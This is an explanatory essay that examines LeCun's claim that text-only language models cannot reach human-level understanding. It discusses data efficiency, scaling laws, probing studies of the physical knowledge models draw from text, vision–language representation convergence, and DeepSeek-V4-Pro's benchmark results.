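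Another reply is that people compare the wrong stages of learning. A teenager who learns to drive in twenty hours has already spent sixteen years learning how roads, objects and other people behave. The model's counterpart to those twenty hours may be in-context learning rather than pretraining. For example, a current model can read the manual for an unfamiliar programming tool and immediately write working code with it. On this view, pretraining corresponds to evolution and infancy together, so it would be expected to take a lot of data. The research group Forethought makes part of this case in *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), which describes in-context learning as already much more sample-efficient and flexible than training from scratch.

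Patel argues, much as Zador did, that the genome is too small to hold a pretrained model, so the learning must happen within a lifetime. This addresses evolution but not infancy, for which he returns to driving. He argues that even if all sixteen years of a teenager's life count as training, the teenager has had at least 1,000 to 10,000 times less data than Waymo and Tesla needed for their cars. That comparison is flawed because the network that steers a car has to fit on the car's computer, and small networks generally need more data than large ones.

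In-context learning is much like a child picking up a board game from its rules, but less like someone learning a trade. The child still remembers the game a week later, whereas a model normally keeps nothing from a prompt unless someone saves it. What a model learns from a prompt may also be shallow. Forethought notes that models learned about their own design, the transformer, from millions of blog posts, tutorials and programs, rather than mastering it by reading the original paper. If someone invented an equally important design tomorrow, a model would have only a few papers to learn from and would probably understand it less well.

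Counting sensory data would make the child look less efficient. Patel estimates that it raises a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. If the total is 100 billion, or about 260 tokens per waking second, a model trained on 30 trillion tokens uses 300 times as much data as a person. But there is no natural way to convert sights into tokens, and the gap disappears if one counts bytes, as LeCun does.

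Patel replies that blind and deaf people are as intelligent as anyone else, so the sensory data they lack can't be what makes people clever. The evidence from blind children supports him. His claim that deaf people who sign take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language is more doubtful, since a deaf child with signing parents sees language all day.

### Could a larger model make up the difference?

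Larger models need less text to reach the same level. Patel estimates that the brain has 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and that a leading model has roughly 5 trillion parameters. If a synapse is comparable to a parameter, models might become as efficient as people once they are twenty or a hundred times bigger.

He rejects this on the basis of a formula that DeepMind researchers fitted to their experiments for the Chinchilla model. It gives a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text:

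loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the part of the text that no model could predict, and A, B, α and β are constants. If developers split a fixed amount of computing optimally between model size and data, the model-size term A / N^α is β/α times the data term, or 0.82 times with the Chinchilla exponents (α = 0.34 and β = 0.28).

An infinitely large model would have a model-size term of zero. The data term could then grow to 1.82 times what it was without raising the loss, so the developers could cut the data by a factor of

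1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

Patel rounds this to ten. By this formula, no increase in size could make up for a gap of 150,000.

The formula is unreliable when data is scarce. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 100 to 400 million tokens. According to the formula, having less data should raise the loss by the same amount whatever the model's size, but in these experiments it raised the loss more for large models. Extra parameters therefore helped less with small amounts of text than the formula predicts. If anything, Patel's factor of ten seems to overstate the benefit of large models.

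A better objection is that loss may be the wrong thing to compare. People are poor at guessing the exact next token on a web page, so by that measure they would look like bad learners at any age. A large model might also become much better at learning from its prompt once its loss falls below some level, and the formula would not show this.

### A slow learner and a learner with a ceiling

A small calculation shows the difference between needing more data and having a limit on what a model can reach. In many experiments, the avoidable part of a model's error follows a power law, falling by the same factor each time the data grows tenfold. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, found that this avoidable error shrinks roughly as D^−0.24, where D is the amount of data, so each tenfold increase multiplies it by 10^−0.24, or about 0.575.

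Suppose two models each get 40 percent of the answers wrong on some test after reading 100 million words. One can remove all its errors by reading more, but the other will always get at least 5 percent wrong because text doesn't contain the answers to some of the questions.

- Without a floor: error = 40% × (D / 10⁸)^−0.24
- With a floor: error = 5% + 35% × (D / 10⁸)^−0.24

| Words read | Error without a floor | Error with a 5% floor |
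|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 40% | 40% |
| 1 billion | 23% | 25% |
| 10 billion | 13% | 17% |
| 100 billion | 7.6% | 12% |
| 1 trillion | 4.4% | 8.8% |
| 10 trillion | 2.5% | 7.2% |
| 100 trillion | 1.5% | 6.3% |

Suppose a child's error is 4.4 percent after 100 million words. The model without a floor needs a trillion words to match the child, which makes it 10,000 times less efficient, but it overtakes the child with more text. The model with a floor never matches the child, however much text it gets. The starting error and the floor are invented, and Kim and colleagues measured the exponent for prediction loss rather than for test scores. The same distinction holds for other values.

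At a billion words, the two models are only two points apart. An experiment with BabyLM-sized data could hardly distinguish them, so the poor performance of small models on questions about everyday objects doesn't show that text has a floor. LeCun's prediction depends on such a floor for knowledge of the physical world. The gap in words is not evidence for one, because the model in the middle column has the same gap without having a floor.

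Kim and colleagues' curves level off at a loss of about 1.9. The researchers suggest that this remaining loss may come from the unpredictability of the text itself, in which case even a perfect predictor would do no better.

### What happens when text runs short

Even without a floor, a model can get stuck if its developers can't find enough data. To go from an error of 2.5 percent to 1 percent, the model in the middle column needs 47 times as much text, or about 470 trillion words. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the amount of text on the web grows by 3 percent a year, while the computing used for pretraining quadruples every year. At those rates, the amount of text would take 130 years to grow 47-fold. Computing is less of an obstacle, because a model that grows in step with its data needs about 2,200 times as much, which would take less than six years.

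Developers can get more out of the text they have by training on it several times. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* summarises a 2023 result that up to four passes are nearly as good as new text, after which the benefit shrinks quickly. Four passes would reduce the 47-fold shortage to about 12-fold. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) reports that a fixed collection of text limits both how large a model is worth training and how many passes are worth making. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) tested both repeating and paraphrasing the text, and found that the gains from each level off as the collection expands.

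Models can also write new training material. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check the answers, so a model can produce millions of correct solutions and learn from them. Patel notes that this works only if the model already has some chance of finding the right answer, which is why developers still pay experts to show it how to solve problems. In most other subjects, checking is harder. Forethought expects progress to slow once models need training examples better than the best human work, since experts can't supply these. It still expects progress to continue, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it.

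Some skills have hardly any written record. The web has plenty of finished financial spreadsheets but few step-by-step accounts of how someone built one, and little about how to run a particular machine in a factory. Forethought calls this a shortage of coverage. It is a more serious problem for a text-only model than a shortage of quantity because, as with the model with a floor, training on more of the same kind of text won't supply what is missing.

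Forethought suggests recording people at work. If 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore head cameras, AI systems would have over 300 years of recorded experience of that job within four months. That might well work, but a model trained on the camera footage would no longer be text-only, so anyone who gets around the data shortage this way concedes part of LeCun's argument.

Forethought puts more weight on the possibility that AI systems will become good enough at research to invent a learning method as efficient as a person's, which people prove can exist. Patel says this is the AI companies' plan, but he leaves open whether AI systems that learn inefficiently can do the research.

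### Learning more from the same text

Forethought considers it unclear how much the sample efficiency of training has improved. One reason is that developers had little incentive to improve it while new text was plentiful. Researchers have begun to work on sample efficiency directly by training models on a fixed amount of text with unlimited computing.

Kim and colleagues limited themselves to 200 million tokens of web text, not much more than the larger BabyLM track allows. With standard methods, models that made too many passes over the text or had too many parameters began to memorise it, and their predictions on new text got worse. The researchers made two main changes. They raised weight decay to as much as thirty times its usual level, which discouraged memorising by pulling each model's internal numbers more strongly towards zero. They also averaged the predictions of several models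 trained separately on the same text.

They estimated that with unlimited computing, the standard method would need 5.17 times as much data to match the result. To match the best combination they actually trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, it would need 3.75 times as much. The final system doesn't have to be large, because a single 300-million-parameter model trained on text written by eight models kept 83 percent of the benefit of averaging them.

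The data savings were larger when the model had already been trained on general text. Kim and colleagues further trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Eight versions combined averaged 40.6 percent on three mathematics tests, while a single model trained in the ordinary way on 73 billion tokens scored 39.2 percent.

Others have since reported similar gains. qlabs.sh's *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) describes a group of models that learned as much from 100 million tokens as an ordinary model learns from a billion. Xu and colleagues had models predict the next token both from the normal text and from a copy with some words hidden, which helped as much as having about 1.3 times as much data. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) reports a change to the network itself that reduced the data needed by between 16 and 41 percent.

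A tenfold saving is impressive for a few weeks' work, but it would only reduce a 100,000-fold gap to a 10,000-fold one. These studies also count each token of text once, even if a model trains on it repeatedly. Kim and colleagues' models went through the text 8 to 16 times each, and the combined systems contained several such models. These methods save text by using more computing, which helps a developer who is running out of text but is weaker evidence about whether machines are starting to learn as children do.

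### Better text or better methods

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (September 2026), Patel and Han tried to measure how much of past pretraining progress came from data. They took a publicly known training method and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, then trained small models on combinations of the two. One run might pair the 2019 method with the 2025 text, and another the 2025 method with the 2019 text. They tested the models on ten sets of fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice questions.

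Better training text cut the computing needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. The 2019 collection had about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 collections come from the whole web, with trained software picking the pages most likely to improve a model.

This result supports Patel's earlier essay, but it measures a reduction in computing rather than in the number of words needed. A model trained on well-chosen text may need fewer tokens, but someone first has to collect a huge amount of text to choose from. Children learn without this selection, from whatever people say around them.

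The experiment probably understates the importance of methods. Patel and Han used small models, and they point out that many inventions mattered because they made very large training runs possible. *measuring the dark energy of ai progress* cites research covering 2012 to 2023, which found that new methods saved more computing for larger models. Careful selection of text may also matter less for large models, which have room for low-quality material.

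### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the newest evidence, the company's internal measurements of how well successive models predict text (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). The measure is log-perplexity, another name for the loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". One gives the model "I really like" and takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigns to "chocolate". Log-perplexity is the average of this value over all the tokens in a test text, and a lower average means better prediction.

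GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. A loss of 0.99 means that the model typically gives the correct next token a 37 percent chance, and a loss of 0.76 means 47 percent. That 10-point difference separates an early chatbot from a system that does original mathematics, so a model's abilities may not show diminishing returns even when its loss does.

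The research organisation METR analysed the record two days later. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the scores of 13 models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

The record doesn't include how much text each model read, so this may not be a sudden improvement in learning. A lower loss can come from more text, a larger model, more computing or a better method, and only some of these reduce the number of words a model needs. Raschka would like to see the same scores plotted against the computing used, but comparing sample efficiency would also require the number of training tokens.

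The timing may also have an ordinary explanation. According to gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining and then applied two years of research at once. The scores fit this account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that they barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. He also mentions that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens, which could distort comparisons with the oldest models, and that the test uses a fairly small amount of text. That text comes from OpenAI's own code, so it is a poor measure of how well the models understand physical objects such as cups and tables.

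Pretraining loss also leaves out everything a model learns afterwards. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published a similar falling curve for Anthropic's models and stressed that it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of general capability. Loss can also fall without a matching gain in capability. Two broad capability indices show no jump to match the sharp drop in loss in 2026. METR has suggested that this may be because models differ in how well they use longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

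## How much about the physical world can be learned from text?

LeCun's argument assumes that people don't write down most of what a child learns by looking and touching. The opposing view is that the structure of the world people perceive affects which words they put together, even when they never describe that structure directly. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) traces a strong version of this view to a 2023 suggestion by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. In this version, text may make other kinds of data redundant because the part of the world that matters to people shows up in language.

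Suppose some old letters mention that the journey from Ashby to Brill takes three hours, from Brill to Corwen four, and from Ashby to Corwen five. If everyone travels in straight lines at the same speed, the three towns must form a right-angled triangle. A reader can therefore draw a map of the towns, even though no letter contains one. The reader would need information from another letter to tell which way is north and whether the map is a mirror image.

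### Reading a map out of a model

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, which changes as it passes through the layers of the network. To find out whether these numbers contain a fact such as latitude, researchers train a probe, a simple formula that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

latitude ≈ w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

Researchers choose the weights using some of the places and test the formula on others. The usual score, R², is 1 if the predictions are perfect and 0 if they are no better than always guessing the average.

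Early studies of this kind looked at colour. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021) compared how text-trained models arrange colour words with how people perceive the colours. The two arrangements were similar, as Wang, Isola and Cheung note in *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025).

In the best-known study of place and time, *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) gave Llama 2, a text-only model, tens of thousands of names and trained probes on its internal numbers. These are the results for the 70-billion-parameter version.

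| Names | What the probe predicts | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Places around the world | Latitude and longitude | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | Latitude and longitude | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | Latitude and longitude | 0.36 |
| Historical figures | Year of death | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books | Release date | 0.89 |
| News headlines | Publication date | 0.75 |

Many of the New York entries were obscure schools and churches, so the low score for New York fits the idea that a model learns what people write about often.

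A probe can locate places well even if the model has no map. If the model only registers which country a place is in, the probe can learn where each country lies and put every place at its country's centre. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore left out one country at a time when training the probe. On an error measure where random guessing scores 0.5, the error for the omitted country rose from 0.07 to 0.16. The probe tended to put the country in the right direction from its neighbours but in the wrong absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence for a real map.

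Names also give away a lot by their spelling. A place that begins with "San" is more likely to be in California or Latin America than in Norway. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how well simple features of the text predict the answer, and then how much of the remaining room for improvement the probe fills:

share recovered = (probe score − score from simple features) ÷ (best possible score − score from simple features)

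For example, if spelling alone scored 0.5 and the best possible score were 1, a probe that scored 0.85 would recover 70 percent of the remaining 0.5. For places in the world and the United States, Garg found that spelling explains between half and two thirds of the raw score. The probes still recovered 63 to 77 percent of the rest, so most of Gurnee and Tegmark's finding holds.

Geography is easy to learn from text because encyclopedias print the coordinates of cities. Colour is a better test of whether structure can be learned from text that doesn't state it, since few people write down how similar two shades look. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) extends the method to the positions of objects in a described scene, including relations such as "above" and "below".

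### Rating words by sense and by limb

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested knowledge of the senses and the body much more broadly. They took about 4,400 English words that people had already rated on 18 features. Seven are general, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. Six concern the senses, including awareness of one's own body, and five concern movements of the feet, hands, mouth, head and torso. A typical question is how much you experience a flower by smelling, or by an action of the leg.

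Four models answered the same questions with the same instructions. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM were trained on text only, while GPT-4 and Gemini were also trained on images. For each feature, the researchers checked whether a model agreed with individual people about as well as people agreed with each other. The table shows how often each model did.

| Features | Text-only models | Models with images |
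|---|---|---|
| General (7) | 6 of 14 | 10 of 14 |
| Senses (6) | 0 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Movement (5) | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

The text-only models never reached the human level on a sensory or movement feature. All six successes in the bottom two rows came from GPT-4, so learning from images did not by itself bring Gemini up to that level.

An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), correlates word ratings from two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with people's average ratings. For pleasantness, both correlations were above 0.90. For how much sight contributes to a word's meaning, the correlation was 0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.76 for GPT-4. For actions of the foot and leg, it was 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.58 for GPT-4.

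Xu and colleagues attribute part of GPT-4's lead to its training on images, because it gained most on the features people associate with sight. That pattern explained 70 percent of the variation in GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5, but only 26 percent of the variation in Gemini's gains over PaLM. The comparison can't isolate the effect of images, since the companies changed much else between models and published few details.

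They offer two explanations for the low scores on movement. One is that people seldom describe their movements, so a model has little to learn from. More or different writing could fix that. The other is that knowledge of movement may depend on having a body in a way that knowledge of colour does not. That would be a permanent limit on what can be learned from text, which LeCun's argument requires.

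### Missing knowledge or a poor answer

A rating is an odd way to test a model, because a model has no experience of flowers. It has to predict the rating people would give on a scale from 0 to 5, and it could use the scale badly even if it has learned exactly what people do with flowers.

*How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* (Wu, Conde and colleagues, 2026) found evidence that this happens. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that also accepts images. Its ratings of how strongly people experience things by sight correlated slightly negatively with people's ratings. Ignorance doesn't easily explain this, because the model can describe a photograph. The researchers then trained it further on human ratings of about 2,400 words. On a test set of English words, a score for how similarly the model and people group words by sense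 and movement rose from 0.19 to 0.72.

Training on Dutch ratings raised the English score to 0.58. These ratings covered only the senses, yet the model's score for movement also rose, from 0.11 to 0.35. The model probably had some of this knowledge already and learned how to report it. But touch and hand movements are correlated in people's ratings, so it may also have inferred one from the other. Training on questions and answers about the same subject helped much less, which suggests that the model had mainly learned to do the rating task.

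*The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeats, with 21 models, experiments in which people list whatever properties come to mind for an abstract word. People often mention bodily feelings and social situations. No model's mix of properties correlated with people's above 0.37, while groups of people correlate with each other above 0.9. When the same models rated properties instead of listing them, they agreed with people better, and larger models did best. A model can therefore have information about bodily experience that rarely appears in the properties it lists.

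Questions with right answers avoid some of these problems. For *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (2025), Yang, Wang and colleagues wrote 1,400 multiple-choice questions that people can answer by imagining a scene. One asks whether frying or steaming fish is louder. Another asks whether your elbows are higher or lower than your hips when you stand with your hands behind your back. People averaged 86 percent, and guessing would score 25 percent. The best model tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024, scored 69 percent.

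Four of the models with vision were built on text-only models, so Yang and colleagues could compare each pair. Vision raised the average score by only 2.3 percentage points. The largest text-only model in these pairs, Qwen2-72B, scored 62 percent, and the version with vision scored 64 percent.

The kind of question mattered much more. A small text-only Llama model scored 71 percent on questions about sound, touch, taste and smell, but 38 percent on visual ones. Many of the visual questions required a model to rotate a shape or work out the position of a body part. People rarely describe the position of their elbows in writing, so a model usually has to derive the answer. These scores show that models from 2024 were weak at spatial reasoning, and newer ones may do better. The models with pictures had nearly the same weakness, so the scores are poor evidence that pictures supply what text lacks.

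### Do language and vision models converge?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and three colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as models improve, they represent the world in increasingly similar ways, whether they learn from text, images or sound. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. On this account, a caption and a photograph each give partial information about the same scene, and a good enough learner could infer the scene from either. If this were entirely true, it would hardly matter whether a machine learned from text or from sight.

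Researchers can't compare the internal numbers of two models directly, because each model has its own arrangement of them. They compare neighbourhoods instead. They take 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions, give the pictures to a vision model and the captions to a language model, and find each item's ten nearest neighbours in both. The score is the average share of neighbours that match:

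score = average of (neighbours in common ÷ 10)

Suppose the vision model places ten coastal pictures nearest to a photograph of a lighthouse, and the language model places the captions of two of those pictures among the ten nearest to the lighthouse's caption. The lighthouse scores 2 out of 10, or 0.2. Two unrelated models would average about 0.01 by chance.

Huh's team found that stronger language models scored higher against DINOv2, a vision model that Meta trained on images without captions. But the scores are low. OpenLlama, the language model that Koepke and colleagues mainly used, scores 0.135, so on average about 1.35 of the ten neighbours match.

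Prompting can raise the score. Wang and colleagues asked a text-only model, Qwen3-32B, to imagine seeing what a caption described and then write about it. They averaged its internal numbers over the text it wrote. Without this instruction, the model wrote about Thailand and Malaysia when given the caption "Nasi goreng Pattaya", and the caption's neighbours included a Sri Lankan lizard. With the instruction, it described fried rice and an omelette, and the neighbours were other dishes. Adding random visual words to a caption lowered the score, so the details had to suit the scene. The practical benefit was small, with the instruction raising a related model's score from 64.8 to 67.1 when it answered questions about pictures from captions alone.

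### Agreement on categories but not on details

The main criticism comes from Koepke and colleagues, who repeated the measurement with many more pictures. A set of only 1,024 items may contain just a few other vehicles to match with a photograph of a car, so both models find the same ones. With millions of items, the two models can find different but sensible matches, with the vision model finding a car in the same pose and the language model finding a caption about the same make.

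With 15 million pairs, the score for agreement between vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The size of the collection alone doesn't explain the drop, because two vision models, or two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on large collections. When the researchers let the neighbourhood grow with the collection, by setting it at 1 percent of all items, agreement between vision and language models stayed stable. The two kinds of model therefore agree on broad categories but arrange the details within them differently.

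Koepke and colleagues used an AI model to write captions of up to 500 words, and the benefit of longer captions levelled off somewhere between 100 and 250 words. Among recent language models, those that did better on tests of reasoning and knowledge no longer matched DINOv2 more closely.

Other researchers have questioned what the scores mean. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) describes a rival "Aristotelian" hypothesis from Fabian Gröger's team, who corrected the scores by comparing them with those for randomly paired items. Most evidence of overall similarity then disappears, but the agreement between small neighbourhoods remains. Koepke and colleagues reply that ten neighbours out of about a thousand is still a coarse measure. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) adds comparisons with untrained models and with models trained on pictures and text together.

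This criticism rules out the idea that text and images are interchangeable. It is weaker evidence that language models lack information about what things look like, because a model can represent a car's pose and still group cars by make. Training on images doesn't reliably change the grouping. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) reports that text-only models and models with vision arrange text in ways that match images about equally well.

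### The LeCun and Balestriero paper

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, which Balestriero and LeCun posted in October 2026, uses the same measure. They trained a text model with only 109 million parameters, without next-token prediction. Cadot reports that an AI influencer responded to the study with "Yann LeCun was right".

Their model learns from different descriptions of the same picture, such as "a boy kicks a ball" and "child playing football in the park". It turns each description into a list of numbers, and training makes the two lists more similar. A second rule stops the model from giving every text the same numbers. Because the two descriptions share a scene but not their wording, the model learns to keep information about the scene and drop the rest. A next-token model has to keep information about the wording, since an author's style helps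 to predict the next word.

The table shows how well several text models matched DINOv2 on the 1,024 Wikipedia items.

| Text model | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Matching descriptions | 109 million | 0.184 |
| Next-token prediction, same texts | 109 million | 0.111 |
| Matching two damaged copies of one text, same texts | 109 million | 0.088 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | 0.154 |
| Llama-3-70B | 70 billion | 0.151 |

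The small model was trained on 116 billion tokens, and the two large ones on 15 to 18 trillion. On its own training collection, next-token prediction needed 42 times as many training examples to reach a given score. In a smaller experiment, training a next-token model on pairs of captions for the same picture raised its score only from 0.042 to 0.043, while the matching method reached 0.062.

Balestriero and LeCun also used the match between the two kinds of model to caption photographs. They took DINOv2's numbers for a picture, applied a single rotation, and passed the result to a language model fine-tuned on text alone, which produced captions such as "A surfer riding a wave on a surfboard". They had fitted the rotation on 30,000 captioned photographs but trained neither network on image-caption pairs.

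This is good evidence that next-token prediction is an inefficient way to learn which scenes look alike. All three small models trained on the same texts, so the method explains the difference between them, although Balestriero and LeCun tuned the settings only for their own method. One of their four full-size training runs reached only 0.121, below both large models, and the four averaged 0.168.

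The comparison with the large models is less fair because an AI captioner that had seen the pictures wrote two of the three texts for each one. In a smaller run without the captioner's texts, the score fell from 0.107 to 0.060. The researchers also needed the pictures to work out which texts described the same scene. They acknowledge both problems and say that their results against the large language models depend on the captioner's texts.

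The paper nevertheless weakens the claim that text can't hold enough information about the physical world. The model that best matched a vision system had never processed an image and had learned about scenes only from text. Captions written by a machine that has seen a picture are still text, but unlike most human writing, they plainly describe what is visible, including things too obvious for a person to mention. The result suggests that text can carry a good deal of visual structure, but that people leave much of it out.

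The proof in the paper doesn't settle how much text leaves out. It shows that an image model and a text model trained in this way would end up with the same arrangement, apart from a rotation. But it assumes that every caption identifies its scene completely, which is what LeCun disputes. The experiments also used the coarse measure that Koepke and colleagues criticise, and their photographs, of surfers for example, don't test whether a model has learned how a cup falls.

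### Facts, perceptual skill and motor skill

Text is best at recording facts, because people state them repeatedly and a model can combine what many writers have said. This includes many facts about the physical world, such as where Lima is, that wet stone is slippery, and that frying is louder than steaming. Facts that everyone takes for granted appear less often, which may help explain the BabyLM models' poor EWoK scores. But a model trained on far more text will encounter more of them.

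Perceptual skill is harder to write down. A reader can learn from a cookbook that a ripe avocado should "give slightly" when squeezed, but not how much is slightly. Cooks learn that by squeezing avocados and cutting them open. Adults born blind know a great deal about what animals look like through facts and inference, but this isn't the same as being able to recognise one in a photograph.

Motor skill is even harder to learn from text. Someone who memorises the rule that a cyclist starting to fall to the left should steer left will still fall off, because riding means sensing the lean and correcting it many times a minute. Even after training on a million hours of video, V-JEPA 2 could not control a robot arm until its developers also trained it on recordings of a robot arm's movements. The low ratings for movement in Xu and colleagues' study fit this pattern, though they measure knowledge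 about movement and not the ability to move.

The limit comes from what people write, not from the use of symbols. An engineer could store a cyclist's every movement as a text file of angles and times, or a photograph as a list of pixel values. Koepke and colleagues point out that a list of pixel values preserves the information in an image but loses the structure that makes the image useful to a learner. Counting such files as text would also make "text-only" meaningless, since any recording can be stored this way, so LeCun's prediction is interesting only if text means ordinary writing.

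## How has the prediction about text-only models fared?

Even if text means ordinary writing, LeCun's prediction is hard to score because it has no date. In an interview clip that circulated in late November 2026, he repeated that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI, as 凤凰网 reported. A text-only model that reached human level would refute that claim, but no number of failed attempts could prove it.

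The lack of a human-level text-only model so far is some evidence that LeCun is right. Suppose someone is 50 percent confident in his prediction and thinks that, if he is wrong, text-only models have a 10 percent chance of reaching human level each year. About three years have passed since D'Cruze reported the forecast in December 2023. Three years without a success are certain if LeCun is right and have a probability of 0.9³, or 73 percent, if he is wrong. The person should therefore raise their confidence in LeCun from 50 to 58 percent. The 10 percent is invented, and even this small rise assumes that developers were trying to reach human level with text alone. Most leading developers now train on images too, so the lack of success is weaker evidence than it looks.

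### What a fair test would look like

After pretraining, developers usually train the model further with reinforcement learning, which gives it feedback on its own attempts that it can't get from reading. But the model still never sees or touches anything, so LeCun's reason for expecting it to fall short applies in full. It is reasonable to count such a model as text-only, although a strict reader could disagree.

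"Human-level" is harder to define. LeCun told Manyika that machines would one day match people in every domain. A text-only model can't meet that standard, because it has no camera or hands and so can't see a plate or pick it up. If the prediction meant only this, it would be true by definition. It is worth testing if it is about what the model understands, which researchers could test in several ways.

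| Test of a text-only model | Result that would count against LeCun | Result that would count for him |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions about unfamiliar physical situations | It answers as well as people do | Its scores level off below people's, however much text it reads |
| A camera or robot arm added after training | It learns to use it from little extra data | It needs as much new data as a model that has never read anything |
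| Expert work in writing, such as mathematics and software | It matches experts | It stays well below them |

Most of the new evidence from 2026 is about expert work.

### A text-only model close to the leaders

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is probably a text-only model. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) lists the training material as mathematics, computer code, web pages, long documents such as scientific papers, and "other high-quality categories". It mentions no images or video, though the last category is vague. The model's 33 trillion training tokens come to about 10¹⁴ bytes, close to LeCun's current estimate of the visual data a four-year-old has taken in.

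Training text from the web unavoidably includes some second-hand visual information. Web pages contain descriptions that people wrote while looking at something, and now also captions from AI models with vision. DeepSeek filters out mass-produced, automatically generated text but probably doesn't catch all of it.

After pretraining, DeepSeek trained specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding, first on worked examples and then by reinforcement learning. It then trained a single model to imitate the specialists. The table compares that model's score with the best score among three closed models that accept images: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

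| Test | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|
| Programming contests (Codeforces rating) | 3,206 | 3,168 |
| Fixing faults in real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 80.6% | 80.8% |
| School mathematics competition (HMMT, February 2026) | 95.2% | 97.7% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 90.1% | 94.3% |
| Very hard mathematics problems (Apex) | 38.3% | 60.9% |

DeepSeek estimated the Codeforces rating by having the model write 32 solutions to each of 114 past contest problems, then calculating the rating those solutions would have earned. The estimated rating would place the model 23rd among human contestants.

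For the 2025 Putnam, a notoriously hard mathematics competition for university students in the United States and Canada, DeepSeek also built the model into a larger system, which scored 120 out of 120. The system wrote proofs in ordinary mathematical language, discarded those it rated as faulty, and used the rest as guides for writing formal proofs, which a computer checked line by line.

A model with no known images in its training data can do mathematics and programming at the level of very strong human competitors. DeepSeek estimated it trailed the best closed models in reasoning by three to six months. The lag isn't evidence that images help, because the companies also differ in computing power, methods and training text.

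Learning to predict text only partly explains these scores. On the HMMT problems, the model scored 31.7 percent when it answered straight away and 95.2 percent when it reasoned at length, a skill DeepSeek had developed through reinforcement learning. On Apex, the scores were 0.4 and 38.3 percent. Someone who defines text-only training as only predicting text could fairly say that the high scores don't count as results of text-only training.

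DeepSeek also tested the model before this later training. It recalled facts far better than the company's previous model, and its score on one test rose from 27 to 63 percent. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most sensible continuation of a short passage, often about an everyday activity, the score rose only from 86 to 88 percent. Scores should flatten like this if text lacks some of what people know about everyday life, but they also flatten when some of a test's questions have debatable answers. These scores can't distinguish between the two explanations.

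### Discoveries by models that also train on images

The most impressive results come from systems that are not text-only. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions a gold-medal performance at the ICPC World Finals, the top programming contest for university teams, and computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. It also mentions a reported formalisation, in the proof-checking language Lean, of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers.

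The leading models have also trained on images, so these achievements don't refute LeCun's prediction. The images probably contributed little, since proofs and programs consist of symbols and DeepSeek came close to the leading models on several mathematics and programming tests without training on images. Confirming this would require retraining one of the leading models on text alone.

A failure by a model trained on both text and images, such as misjudging a photograph, also doesn't show what a text-only model can't learn. If LeCun's supporters don't count a proof written by such a model as evidence against the prediction, they can't count its mistakes as evidence for it.

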